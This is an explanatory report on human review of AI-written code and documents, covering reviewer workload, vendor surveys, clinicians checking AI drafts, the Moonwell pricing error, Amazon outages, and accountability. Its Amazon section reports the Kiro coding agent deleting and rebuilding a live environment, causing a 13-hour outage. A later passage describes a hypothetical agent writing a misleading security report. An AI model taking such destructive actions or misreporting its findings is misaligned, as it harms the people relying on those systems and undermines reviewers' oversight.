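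One team reported in an anonymous post that it had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each request needs one reviewer, that makes five per person per day. At half an hour each, reviewing would take 12.5 hours a week, about four times the median of three hours that Dorner and colleagues found in their survey. A reviewer who spent only three hours a week would have about seven minutes per request.

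Baltes and colleagues compare the problem to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource and together they exhaust it. Here the resource is reviewers' attention. The requester gets credit for the change, while someone else has to check it. Baltes and colleagues cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which stopped paying for reports of security holes after AI-generated reports took up its maintainers' time without identifying real ones. Those reports were documents, so the imbalance affects documents as well as code.

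In the posts, developers also describe losing interest. One asked why he should save an hour of writing code, which he liked, only to spend it cleaning up code, which he did not. Another said that a colleague's clumsy code could still contain flashes of deep understanding, but AI slop had none.

The search phrase selected for unhappy people, since developers pleased with AI-written code have little reason to call it slop. The researchers also dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. They make no claim about how common the complaints are, and the posts they studied are now more than a year old.

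### Which person stays accountable

Programmers in several of these sources insist that a person must remain responsible for AI-written code, but they disagree about who that should be. In the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected, people mostly hold the requester responsible. One widely endorsed comment was "It's not AI's code, it's my code". Some organisations have made this a formal rule, so whoever opens a pull request owns it and cannot blame the AI system.

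Dorner and colleagues asked open questions about the future of code review that did not focus on AI, but many respondents brought it up. Several expected human reviewers to stay responsible and to go on judging whether code was correct and what risks it posed to the organisation, though the researchers did not count how many held this view. Some also thought reviewers might have to check an AI system's review as well as the code itself.

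Under a rule that "a human is accountable," the requester and the reviewer can each still rely on the other's checks unless the rule specifies who is accountable and what that person must check.

### What developers and managers say in surveys

Industry surveys reach more people, but most of their sponsors sell to the software teams being studied. The surveys' findings also conflict on basic facts. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that with AI, reviews take longer for 29% of respondents, less time for 24%, and the same time for 47%. LeadDev publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, and it produced the underlying report with Harness, which sells tools for releasing software.

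The five-point gap between "longer" and "shorter" could easily be due to chance, even if the respondents had been a random sample of a few hundred people. The two partners also describe the sample differently. LeadDev's *The State of AI-Driven Software Releases 2026* (2026) refers to more than 400 engineers, while Harness's *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) refers to 500 engineering leaders.

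They also word the 29% differently. Harness gives it as the share "spending more time on code review than before", which can happen without each review taking longer. For example, a developer who goes from reviewing 10 changes a week for 30 minutes each to reviewing 20 for 20 minutes each spends 6 hours 40 minutes instead of 5 hours, a third more in total, although each change gets less time.

Among respondents whose organisations require a person to review every line of AI-written code, 38% spend more time on review. Harness reports that 57% have such a requirement. If both figures cover the same people, about 17% of the remaining respondents spend more time on review. The requirement may explain the difference, but organisations with riskier software may also be more likely to have it.

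New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 managers and executives in the United States, all with a say in buying technology. New Relic sells software that monitors programs while they run. Of those surveyed, 94% rated AI-written code higher in quality than human-written code, but 78% reported more incidents in live software and 86% said senior staff spent more time fixing code.

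New Relic concludes that AI-written code looks better in review and performs worse in use. This fits the theory that reviewers check polished work less carefully, but the survey does not establish that theory. The managers surveyed reported more incidents overall, which higher output alone could explain, and they did not compare the incident rates of AI-written and human-written code. The report's claim that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many serious problems comes from CodeRabbit's count, not from the survey. LeadDev's article repeats the same count, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

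In the same survey, 62% of managers said their teams often or always trust AI-written code enough to release it without checking it line by line. In the Harness survey, however, 57% of respondents said they still review every line. The two surveys may have reached very different companies, or some teams may require line-by-line review without doing it. Surveys also differ on how much code AI writes, which suggests different samples. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) reports that most teams use AI for at most a quarter of their code, whereas two-thirds of the managers in New Relic's survey put the share between 51% and 75%.

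Two more companies have published surveys on the subject. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one by Undo, which makes debugging software. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (Sonar, 2026) announces one by Sonar, which sells tools that check code.

| Sponsor | Who answered | What it sells | Main complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
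| New Relic | 200 US managers and executives | Monitoring software | More incidents in live software |
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders in the US and UK | Debugging software | Engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code |
| Sonar | More than 1,100 developers | Code-checking tools | Checking has become the new bottleneck |

Each company found a problem that its own products address. The answers may still be accurate, since a company that sells debugging software has good reason to know about bugs. But its interests probably affect what it asks. In the New Relic and Undo surveys, managers also had to estimate how other people spend their time, and few managers could know an engineer's debugging hours to a tenth of an hour.

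Reported trust in AI also seems to depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), which summarises DORA's 2025 survey, reports that 59% of respondents said AI had improved code quality, compared with the 94% of New Relic's managers who preferred AI-written code. In the same DORA survey, 30% trusted AI only a little or not at all.

### Hospital staff who check their own drafts

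Clinicians who use a chatbot to draft a document usually review the draft themselves. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated university. The researchers invited 315 people between January and March 2026 and analysed answers from 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists.

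Fifty-six of them used AI at least once a week to write, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents. Most used ChatGPT, usually for referral letters and hospital discharge summaries. The 56 estimated that they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six (64.3%) had come across at least one clinically relevant error, meaning one that could have affected a patient's care or safety if uncorrected.

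Some clinicians may have skimmed the simple passages in the remaining 30% of outputs and concentrated on drug doses and diagnoses, which could be a sensible use of time. Clinicians may also have missed errors in the outputs they checked line by line. In the simulation with faulty replies to patients, doctors left serious errors in some of the drafts they edited.

Users who trusted AI more reported checking a smaller share of its work. Those who had encountered an error checked 74.1% of outputs on average, compared with 63.5% for those who had not. Stoiacovici and colleagues see this as consistent with people becoming more careful after an error, but checking more could instead be the reason they found errors. People who check less may encounter just as many without noticing.

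The users thought AI saved them about 26 minutes of paperwork a day, but they reported spending more time on documentation than non-users (128 minutes a day compared with 115). They may have had more to write, which could also be why they turned to AI.

Half of non-users feared legal liability, compared with a quarter of regular users. That fear may keep some people from using AI, or regular use without trouble may reduce the fear. Only about one in five people in either group knew of any institutional guidance on using AI, so most users decided for themselves how much checking was enough.

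The survey also included nine questions on emotional exhaustion from the widely used Maslach Burnout Inventory. After adjustment for differences such as age and profession, regular AI users scored 1.7 points lower than non-users on a scale from 0 to 54. The margin of error ran from 5.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher, so regular users could have been noticeably less exhausted than non-users, equally exhausted or slightly more exhausted. The comparison covers the whole job, so it does not isolate the effect of checking drafts.

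### Junior doctors and AI-written ward notes

Whether checking feels like a burden depends partly on the work it replaces. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten first-year doctors in Ireland for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*. The interviews followed simulated ward rounds in which an AI scribe listened to the conversation and wrote notes that the doctors then had to check.

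One doctor said the scribe "creates another job", because somebody has to make sure the notes are right, but still expected checking notes to be quicker than writing them. At work, these doctors wrote notes by hand, often hours after seeing the patient. Some said a complex discharge summary could take more than half an hour and that they always had a backlog. The programmers who complained about slop had lost a task they enjoyed, whereas these doctors hoped to lose one they found tiring and frustrating, so loss of interest may be a smaller problem for clinical notes than for code.

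The doctors noticed some errors, such as "axial dressing" for Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing. They worried more about wrong drug names, doses and follow-up times. One thought a few typing errors were still better than unreadable handwriting.

Another suggested that one junior doctor could check and print all the notes, leaving the others free for urgent work. This would save time, but the doctor checking a note might not have seen the patient. Although she might spot an odd spelling, she could not tell from the note alone that the scribe had left out an allergy the patient mentioned.

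None of the ten had used a scribe on a real ward, so they were predicting its effect on their work. They had just tried one after a ten-minute demonstration, and their interviewer was researching the technology. Doctors tired from a long run of night shifts might have less patience with the extra task.

### Measuring tiredness directly

None of these surveys or interviews measured how tired reviewers were while checking AI-written work, or whether they missed more errors as they tired. The Romanian exhaustion scores come closest, but they compare people who use AI with people who do not.

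Self-reports cannot show whether workload or fatigue makes reviewers miss errors, because reviewers do not know about the errors they overlooked. They may also exaggerate how carefully they check, especially if their employer expects them to read everything. If a reviewer says she feels tired and skims, the tiredness may have caused the skimming, or a long queue may have caused both.

A direct study could give reviewers AI-written code changes or letters with planted faults, in random order, over a normal afternoon. The reviewers would rate their tiredness every half-hour, and researchers would compare how many faults they found early and late. Giving half of the reviewers a proper break would show whether rest helps them find faults again. To separate tiredness from queue pressure, researchers could also vary how many items each reviewer sees waiting while keeping the actual workload the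 same. Loss of interest would take longer to study, because researchers would have to follow the same people for months as their work shifts from writing to checking.

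## Two incidents: the Moonwell pricing error and Amazon's outages

A loss or an outage can expose a fault that reviewers overlooked and lead other people to trace who approved it. In early 2026 this happened at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, and at Amazon. Moonwell's code and transactions are public, so outsiders could trace its error from the pull request to the resulting loss. Amazon's records are private, so outsiders have had to rely on leaked documents and the company's replies.

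### How a Moonwell loan works

Moonwell lets users deposit cryptocurrency for others to borrow. It runs on a blockchain, a public record of transactions shared by many computers. Borrowers must pledge other cryptocurrency worth more than the loan as collateral, because an anonymous borrower would be hard to pursue for the debt. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, Moonwell held about $90 million of its users' assets at the time of the error.

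Moonwell's software gets the value of the collateral from a price feed, called an oracle. If that value falls too close to the size of the loan, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral of about the same value, plus a small bonus. This process, called liquidation, normally protects lenders because somebody repays the loan while the collateral still covers it. Automated trading programs, or bots, constantly look for loans to liquidate.

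The collateral in this case was cbETH, a token issued by the exchange Coinbase. It represents ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. Because the token includes those rewards, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. Finding its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

dollars per cbETH = (ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH)

With ether at about $1,964, the correct price was about $2,200. Moonwell's new price feed left out the price of ether and reported 1.12, which the software read as $1.12. That was too low by a factor of nearly 2,000.

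Suppose a borrower had pledged 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. The software now valued her collateral at $11.20, so a bot could repay $11.20 of her debt and take all ten tokens. Leaving out fees and bonuses, the money would move like this:

| | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- |
| The bot's owner | +$21,989 |
| The borrower, who keeps the $10,000 and never repays it | −$12,000 |
| The lenders | −$9,989 |

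The lenders' $9,989 is bad debt, a loan with no collateral behind it. If the borrower repaid the rest of her loan, the lenders would lose nothing and she would lose $21,989.

### Who approved the change

The fullest account of Moonwell's pricing error is *Moonwell*, an anonymous article on Rekt, a site that covers crypto losses. The error entered the code through pull request 578, which a regular contributor with the username anajuliabit submitted to let Moonwell capture some of the profit that bots make from price updates. A line in the record of the edits listed Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, as co-author.

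Several checks followed:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Copilot, an AI tool, reviewed the code | It covered all four changed files and left four comments, but missed the wrong price |
| People reviewed the code | They approved it |
| Automated tests | None checked whether a price was realistic |
| Holders of Moonwell's token voted | 99.1% voted in favour |
| Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, monitored the live service | It noticed the wrong price within four minutes |

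Neither Rekt nor Protos names the human reviewers or reports how long they spent on the review. It is also unclear whether an outside specialist audited the code. Pashov, a security auditor who drew attention to Claude's role, said only that an auditor had "possibly" reviewed it.

Rekt's list of Claude's edits does not include the line that set the faulty price. One edit sensibly made a test reject negative prices by requiring every price to be above zero, but the faulty price of $1.12 met that requirement. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that Claude worked on the change and did not point out the fault.

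Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy argued that an automated test of the whole system would normally catch this kind of error, whoever wrote the code. He also gave the pull request to Claude and asked which price source was wrong and why. Answering that question is much easier than reviewing the code, because he had already told Claude that there was an error and roughly where to look, while a reviewer must first suspect one.

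The monitoring result suggests that the error was hard to notice in the code but obvious in the output. A reviewer reading the four files had to realise that a multiplication was missing, while anyone who saw a $2,200 token listed at $1.12 would have known that something was wrong. If a reviewer had run the new feed on a test copy and compared its prices with the market, they would probably have found the error in minutes.

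The vote added much less protection than you would expect from the 99.1% figure. Most voters presumably considered whether they wanted the upgrade, and trusted that the developers had checked the code. The contributor was also working very fast. Protos reports that observers pointed to more than 1,000 commits (saved sets of edits) on the contributor's profile in one week. Many could have been tiny or automatic, but a person who produced 140 substantial commits a day could not have examined each one closely.

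### Five days without a fix

The change took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February 2026, and bots began liquidating loans immediately. Four minutes later, Anthias Labs cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped new loans at the false price, but the bots could still seize the collateral behind existing ones. Moonwell could correct the price only through another vote and a compulsory waiting period, which together took five days.

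Such delays are usually meant to give users time to inspect a change and object. The faulty change had presumably gone through a similar wait, so people had probably had days to find the error before it did any harm. Once the change was live, the delay prolonged the damage.

Rekt puts the bad debt at $1,779,045. The largest part, about $1.03 million, was owed in cbETH. Most of that probably came from users who saw the false price and borrowed cbETH against very little collateral. At the true price, $1.03 million is about 470 cbETH, which Moonwell's software would have valued at about $526 at the false price.

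Borrowers lost money too. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports the Moonwell team's estimate that 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million. The team calculated each borrower's loss as the value of their seized tokens minus the debt that liquidators had repaid. This corresponds to the $21,989 in the example above, which includes money the lenders lose if the borrower never repays. Adding the $2.68 million to the bad debt would therefore count some losses twice. The estimate is higher than the value of about $2.4 million for the 1,096 seized tokens in early reports, presumably because liquidations continued after that count.

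Under the plan, the borrowers would immediately share about $310,000, roughly 12 cents for each dollar lost. The other $2.37 million would come from Moonwell's fees and similar income within 12 months, so repayment would depend on the service keeping enough customers. Token holders still had to approve the plan. The Cryptonomist's article covers the proposal and does not establish that anyone was paid. According to a note at its end, the article was produced with AI support and reviewed by journalists.

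The plan described compensation as a matter of accountability, because the borrowers had done nothing wrong. But the money would come from a shared treasury and future income, and the people who had approved the pull request would not have to pay anything themselves.

### How much to blame on AI

On 17 February, Pashov posted that Claude Opus 4.6 "wrote vulnerable code", in a message that ForkLog reproduces. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he later conceded that even a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and he criticised Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough.

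Not every record of the incident reflects his concession. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, still attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude co-authored. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated. Someone using the database to count AI failures would include Moonwell without learning that the authorship of the faulty line is uncertain.

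Moonwell's history also supports Pashov's later view. During a market crash on 10 October 2025, its price feeds differed from the prices on exchanges, and the service took on about $1.7 million in bad debt. On 4 November, a feed valued one token at about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against the false price within 30 seconds, according to the same site's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The November loss was twice as large as February's, and none of these accounts attributes it to AI-written code.

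A simple limit on how far a price could move at once would have blocked both the $5.8 billion token price and the $1.12 one, so Moonwell had a reason to add such a limit three months before Claude's name appeared on the pull request. Moonwell was also short of money for compensation. In November, token holders voted to spend about $1.7 million of reserves on bad debt, mainly from October. The proposal, Fechuky's *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves*, noted that this was not enough to cover November's losses as well.

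AI may still have made the error harder to catch. Rekt argues that Claude's tidy, defensive edits made the whole change look sound, and polish seems to make some reviewers less suspicious. But this explanation remains a guess, because none of Moonwell's reviewers has publicly described what they looked at or why they approved the change.

### What Amazon's documents and denials cover

Amazon's shopping website had several outages in one week in early March 2026. The longest lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to buy anything or check their accounts. Amazon attributed that one to a faulty software release.

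The company then called engineers to a meeting about the problem. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents". Among the contributing factors, the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI for which Amazon had not yet established safeguards. It also mentioned a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault could affect many systems.

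Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Fortune (2026), and CNBC also reported the deletion. The writer may have corrected a wrong guess, or someone may have wanted to protect Amazon's reputation. Early explanations of an outage often change, so the deletion alone doesn't show which version was right.

Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the incidents discussed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

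The two accounts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they appear to. Amazon's statement is about outages in a single week, while the trend in the note went back to the third quarter of the previous year, according to Fortune. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several incidents over those months but only one that week.

They also use different categories. "AI-assisted changes" can include a change that a person typed after consulting a chatbot, while "AI-written code" does not. In its statement, Amazon calls the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI" and blames an engineer's error and systems that let it spread too far. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocks this distinction. Amazon has a point, since a colleague who relied on the same wiki page could have given the same advice, though a colleague might also have known that the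 page was out of date. In the terms of the automation research, the engineer may have made an error of commission. The machine's output was advice, which is closer to a document than to code.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a separate dispute with the Financial Times. In December 2025, engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to change a tool that customers use to track their costs. The newspaper reported that Kiro deleted and rebuilt the tool's environment, which put the tool out of action for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a person for setting the access controls wrongly, according to GeekWire, and said the interruption affected one service in one region.

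### The disputed sign-off rule

According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. This remedy was the most widely repeated detail from the briefing note. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* treated it as a new rule already in force.

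Amazon denies that it "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". That wording alone would allow for an older rule, or for a proposal that managers later dropped. But Fortune reports that Amazon also said junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes at all. This contradicts the note as the Financial Times described it. Nobody outside Amazon can say whether the rule ever applied, so outsiders cannot use the company's later record to judge whether the rule works.

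After the December incident, AWS did confirm a different rule, which made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

### Testing senior sign-off

Other companies might adopt senior sign-off whether or not Amazon did. A senior engineer often knows things that the change itself does not show, such as which wiki pages are out of date and which other systems depend on the one being changed. She may also find it easier than a junior colleague would to refuse a change that everybody is waiting for.

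That knowledge might have prevented the wiki incident, but only if the change had reached her. An engineer made the change after reading an AI tool's advice, so a rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered it. A rule that also covered changes based on AI advice would have depended on him mentioning the advice. Neither rule would have applied if he was senior himself, and Amazon has not said whether he was.

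Sign-off would have done little to stop Kiro unless the agent had to wait for permission before deleting anything. Limiting what the agent could delete would have been more reliable, because it doesn't require anyone to notice a problem. At Moonwell, people had already reviewed the change, and if Pashov is right that a senior developer could have made the error, a senior reviewer could have missed it too.

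The rule would also create a queue. Suppose a senior engineer sets aside two hours a day for sign-offs and each one takes her 20 minutes on average, so she can handle at most 30 a week. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to sign-off, counted in her reviewing hours:

average time = s / (1 − ρ)

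Here s is the average length of a review and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of her reviewing time already in use. These are made-up figures, but they show how quickly the delay can grow:

| Requests a week | Reviewing time in use | Average time to sign-off | In working days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% | 1 hour | 0.5 |
| 24 | 80% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.8 |
| 27 | 90% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.7 |
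| 29 | 97% | 10 hours | 5 |
| 40 | More than she has | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 20 requests to 27 adds about a third to her work but more than triples the delay. If requests doubled to 40, as requests per reviewer did at the company that He and colleagues studied, the queue would grow by ten every week.

She could spend more hours reviewing, which would take time from her own engineering. The Decoder describes this as a shift from building software to reviewing what machines have built. She could also let the queue grow, but her colleagues would complain. Or she could read faster and miss more faults, which would be the hardest of the three responses for her manager to detect.

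Outages would add to the pressure on senior engineers, who often have to fix them. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. A rule adopted in response to outages could therefore add work for the engineers who are already busiest.

Engineers might also stop mentioning that they used AI if doing so meant a two-day wait. A rule based on the damage a change could do would avoid this, because it would apply regardless of who or what wrote the code. The senior engineer would also get fewer requests, as long as most changes could not stop customers from paying.

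### What incident reports leave out

An incident report can show that a particular failure is possible and which checks missed it. Moonwell's error got past an AI reviewer, human reviewers, the tests and a vote, and accounts of it point to a specific missing test. Another lending service could add that test without knowing how common such errors are.

But incidents alone cannot show how well reviewers perform, because the faults they catch never become incidents. Two teams could each have ten incidents in a year even if reviewers caught ten of 20 faults (50%) on one team and 990 of 1,000 (99%) on the other.

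Counts of AI-related incidents can mislead for another reason. If AI helps with 80% of a company's changes, and those changes are as faulty as the rest, about 80% of the incidents caused by changes will involve AI. The count will rise as people use AI more, even if AI doesn't make changes riskier. To compare changes made with and without AI, researchers would need to know how many of each went live without causing an incident.

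They would also need to know which changes involved AI. Outsiders learned of Claude's part in the Moonwell change from the public record, and of the AI advice at Amazon only because the company described it while defending itself. There may be no trace when a programmer copies a chatbot's answer, or when an engineer rejects bad advice before acting on it. Moonwell's reviewers may have caught other pricing errors before February, but the only evidence would be a comment on an old pull request.

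## When a signature makes someone responsible

Moonwell's reviewers approved a price feed that was wrong by a factor of nearly 2,000. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have noticed and whether they were free to reject it, as well as on the approval itself.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually say someone is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, relaxes the knowledge requirement, so not knowing is no excuse if a reasonable person would have found out.

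Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes, or 0.3 seconds per line, to approve a 2,000-line change from a coding agent, and one line contains a serious fault. In the eye-tracking experiment with false AI labels, programmers spent about 15 seconds on six lines of nested conditions. At that pace, she would need about 83 minutes. She has little chance of finding the fault, so it seems unfair to blame her for not knowing about it. But she knows that she hasn't read most of the change. If she approves it without saying so, her colleagues can reasonably blame her for misleading them.

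Her control depends on what happens if she refuses. If she can send the change back and ask for smaller pieces, she controls the approval even though she didn't control the code. If her manager set the ten-minute limit and would overrule her, much of the control and responsibility belongs to the manager. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) likewise says that a team that counts approval as its human control should keep agents' changes small enough for one reviewer to read.

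### The reviewer who could have refused

The case for holding the reviewer responsible is that she chose to approve the work and other people relied on her approval. If she could approve unread work and owe nobody an explanation, her approval would be worthless to them. Other professions already hold people responsible for what they sign. Deborah Johnson (2014) points out in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that when licensed engineers sign off the drawings for technologies they design, they are legally liable for those technologies.

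Many programmers accept this duty. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who judges every AI-written line as if he had written it himself. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, cites a study in which 30 participants felt less ownership of code as AI contributed more of it, but remained about as willing to answer for it. But being willing to answer for code doesn't show that someone has checked it. Another developer quoted alongside Ronacher admits to no longer reading most of the code.

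In *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), Mark Seemann imagines a programmer telling a judge that a language model wrote the bug. The judge replies that he cannot send the model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off the release. Seemann cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for developers taking the blame. It is a poor precedent for reviewers who overlook a fault, because the engineers who went to prison had knowingly helped to cheat emissions tests.

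The right to refuse is also less useful in practice than it sounds. A reviewer can easily refuse one change, but if she refused every change she didn't have time to read, she might refuse most of them, and few people could keep their jobs if they did that.

### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for an accident often falls on a person who had little control over the machine involved. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

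One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled a recoverable stall. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The autopilot had also met its certification standard, which required it only to give the pilots a set amount of time to take over, so under that standard the failure could only be the pilots'.

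Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misidentified her, and its built-in emergency braking was off. Public attention soon turned to the safety driver, who was looking down. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she was supposed to be watching the road, but she had not turned off the emergency braking.

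Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technician had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the story became public. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. She also writes about public perceptions, not legal liability.

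Some proposals for AI-assisted review could create the arrangement she describes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent writes a confident but misleading security report and a developer approves it without checking. The paper acknowledges that liability for a resulting breach would be hard to determine. It proposes leaving the final merge to people, so that every AI judgement is tied to the person who authorised it. This ensures that the approver's name is recorded, but it doesn't make it easier for them to recognise that the report is misleading.

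The contracts for AI tools also put responsibility on the user. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the terms of seven providers with the documentation for four coding agents. The terms for Cursor, one of the agents, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. But according to its documentation, Cursor can evaluate a change itself and record the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation they collected that would record whether the user had done the required evaluation. Their preprint covers only what the companies publish, so it cannot show how often users skip this step.

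### Oversight that people cannot carry out

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He says the policies therefore cause harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when the system fails.

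On Green's account, a hospital that buys a drafting tool because "a doctor reviews every message" should first have to show that its doctors catch the tool's errors. Doctors in the simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, which suggests that many hospitals would struggle to show this. Green's argument is weaker for code, because automated tests can find many faults without relying on a reviewer's attention. He studied government decisions about people, which there may be no way to test for correctness.

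The EU's AI Act partly addresses this objection. It requires organisations using systems it classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But as Farrag and Saber observe, the act's classification does not put coding agents in that group.

The reviewer and the organisation can both be responsible under these arguments. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines without reading them has broken a promise to her colleagues, and the manager who gave her ten minutes made that promise impossible to keep. If the company investigates only the reviewer, her replacement will face the same ten-minute limit.

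### Whether anyone is left to answer

*The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. Normally the manufacturer is responsible when a machine departs from its specification, and the operator is responsible for what happens when it works as specified. A machine that learns while in use fits neither rule. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong.

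Matthias considered having a human expert verify the machine's work and accept responsibility for it. He rejected this for an automatic cancer test because the test was meant for places with no expert available. If every machine could have an expert checking it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. His argument is too strong for AI-written code, because checking a change can take much less time than writing it. But a more thorough check saves less time, so a company may not be able to get both the full time saving and a reviewer who can answer for the code.

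A reviewed change is also easier to answer for than Matthias's lift, because the reviewer can read the finished code and does not have to predict what the agent will write. Camargo imagines a model inserting a division by zero into a university's enrolment software. Nobody could have predicted this, but once the line is in the program, it fails every time it runs. Matthias's argument applies better to an agent that acts without waiting for approval.

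Deborah Johnson replies that no technology creates a responsibility gap on its own. People decide whether to use a machine they cannot fully control, then decide separately whether anyone must answer for it. The law already makes people answer for things they did not control. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation without having been careless, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employees' negligence. Johnson adds that keeping people responsible gives developers a reason to make their products safe. Matthias seems to have moved towards holding companies responsible. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

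The reply works well for compensation, since an injured person needs someone to pay, but less well for blame, because making an employer pay does not show that anybody acted badly.

### Lawyers who signed invented cases

Court filings are a practical way to test these arguments, because a signature on a filing has a defined meaning and judges publish their reasons. A lawyer who files a real-looking case that a language model invented has put a false document before the court.

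Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign most papers filed in a civil case. By presenting the paper, that person certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or likely will be. The person certifies this only to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A law firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers.

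The first prominent case was Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists it under fabricated case law. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief that cited fabricated cases. He was not admitted to that court, so a colleague signed the brief, having read it for style but not looked up the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined both men and their firm $5,000 jointly. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but said that the rules give them a gatekeeping role. The two had also stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers questioned them, which weighed heavily in his finding of bad faith.

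In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a judge in Alabama sanctioned a supervisor as well as the lawyers who prepared the motions. A lawyer defending a former prison commissioner had used ChatGPT to add citations to a colleague's drafts. Neither the colleague nor the head of the team, whose name was also on the filings, checked the citations. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which licenses lawyers. She used the court's inherent powers because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence. She did not sanction the firm, which had its own rules on AI.

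In Ayinde v. Haringey (2025), the English High Court looked beyond the individual lawyer to those who supervise and manage lawyers. A junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. It found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but did not pursue this, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. Instead, it referred her and the solicitor in charge of the case to their regulators. In a second case, heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, which the court did not accept as an excuse. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against false citations, and warned that they would be asked at future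 hearings whether they had.

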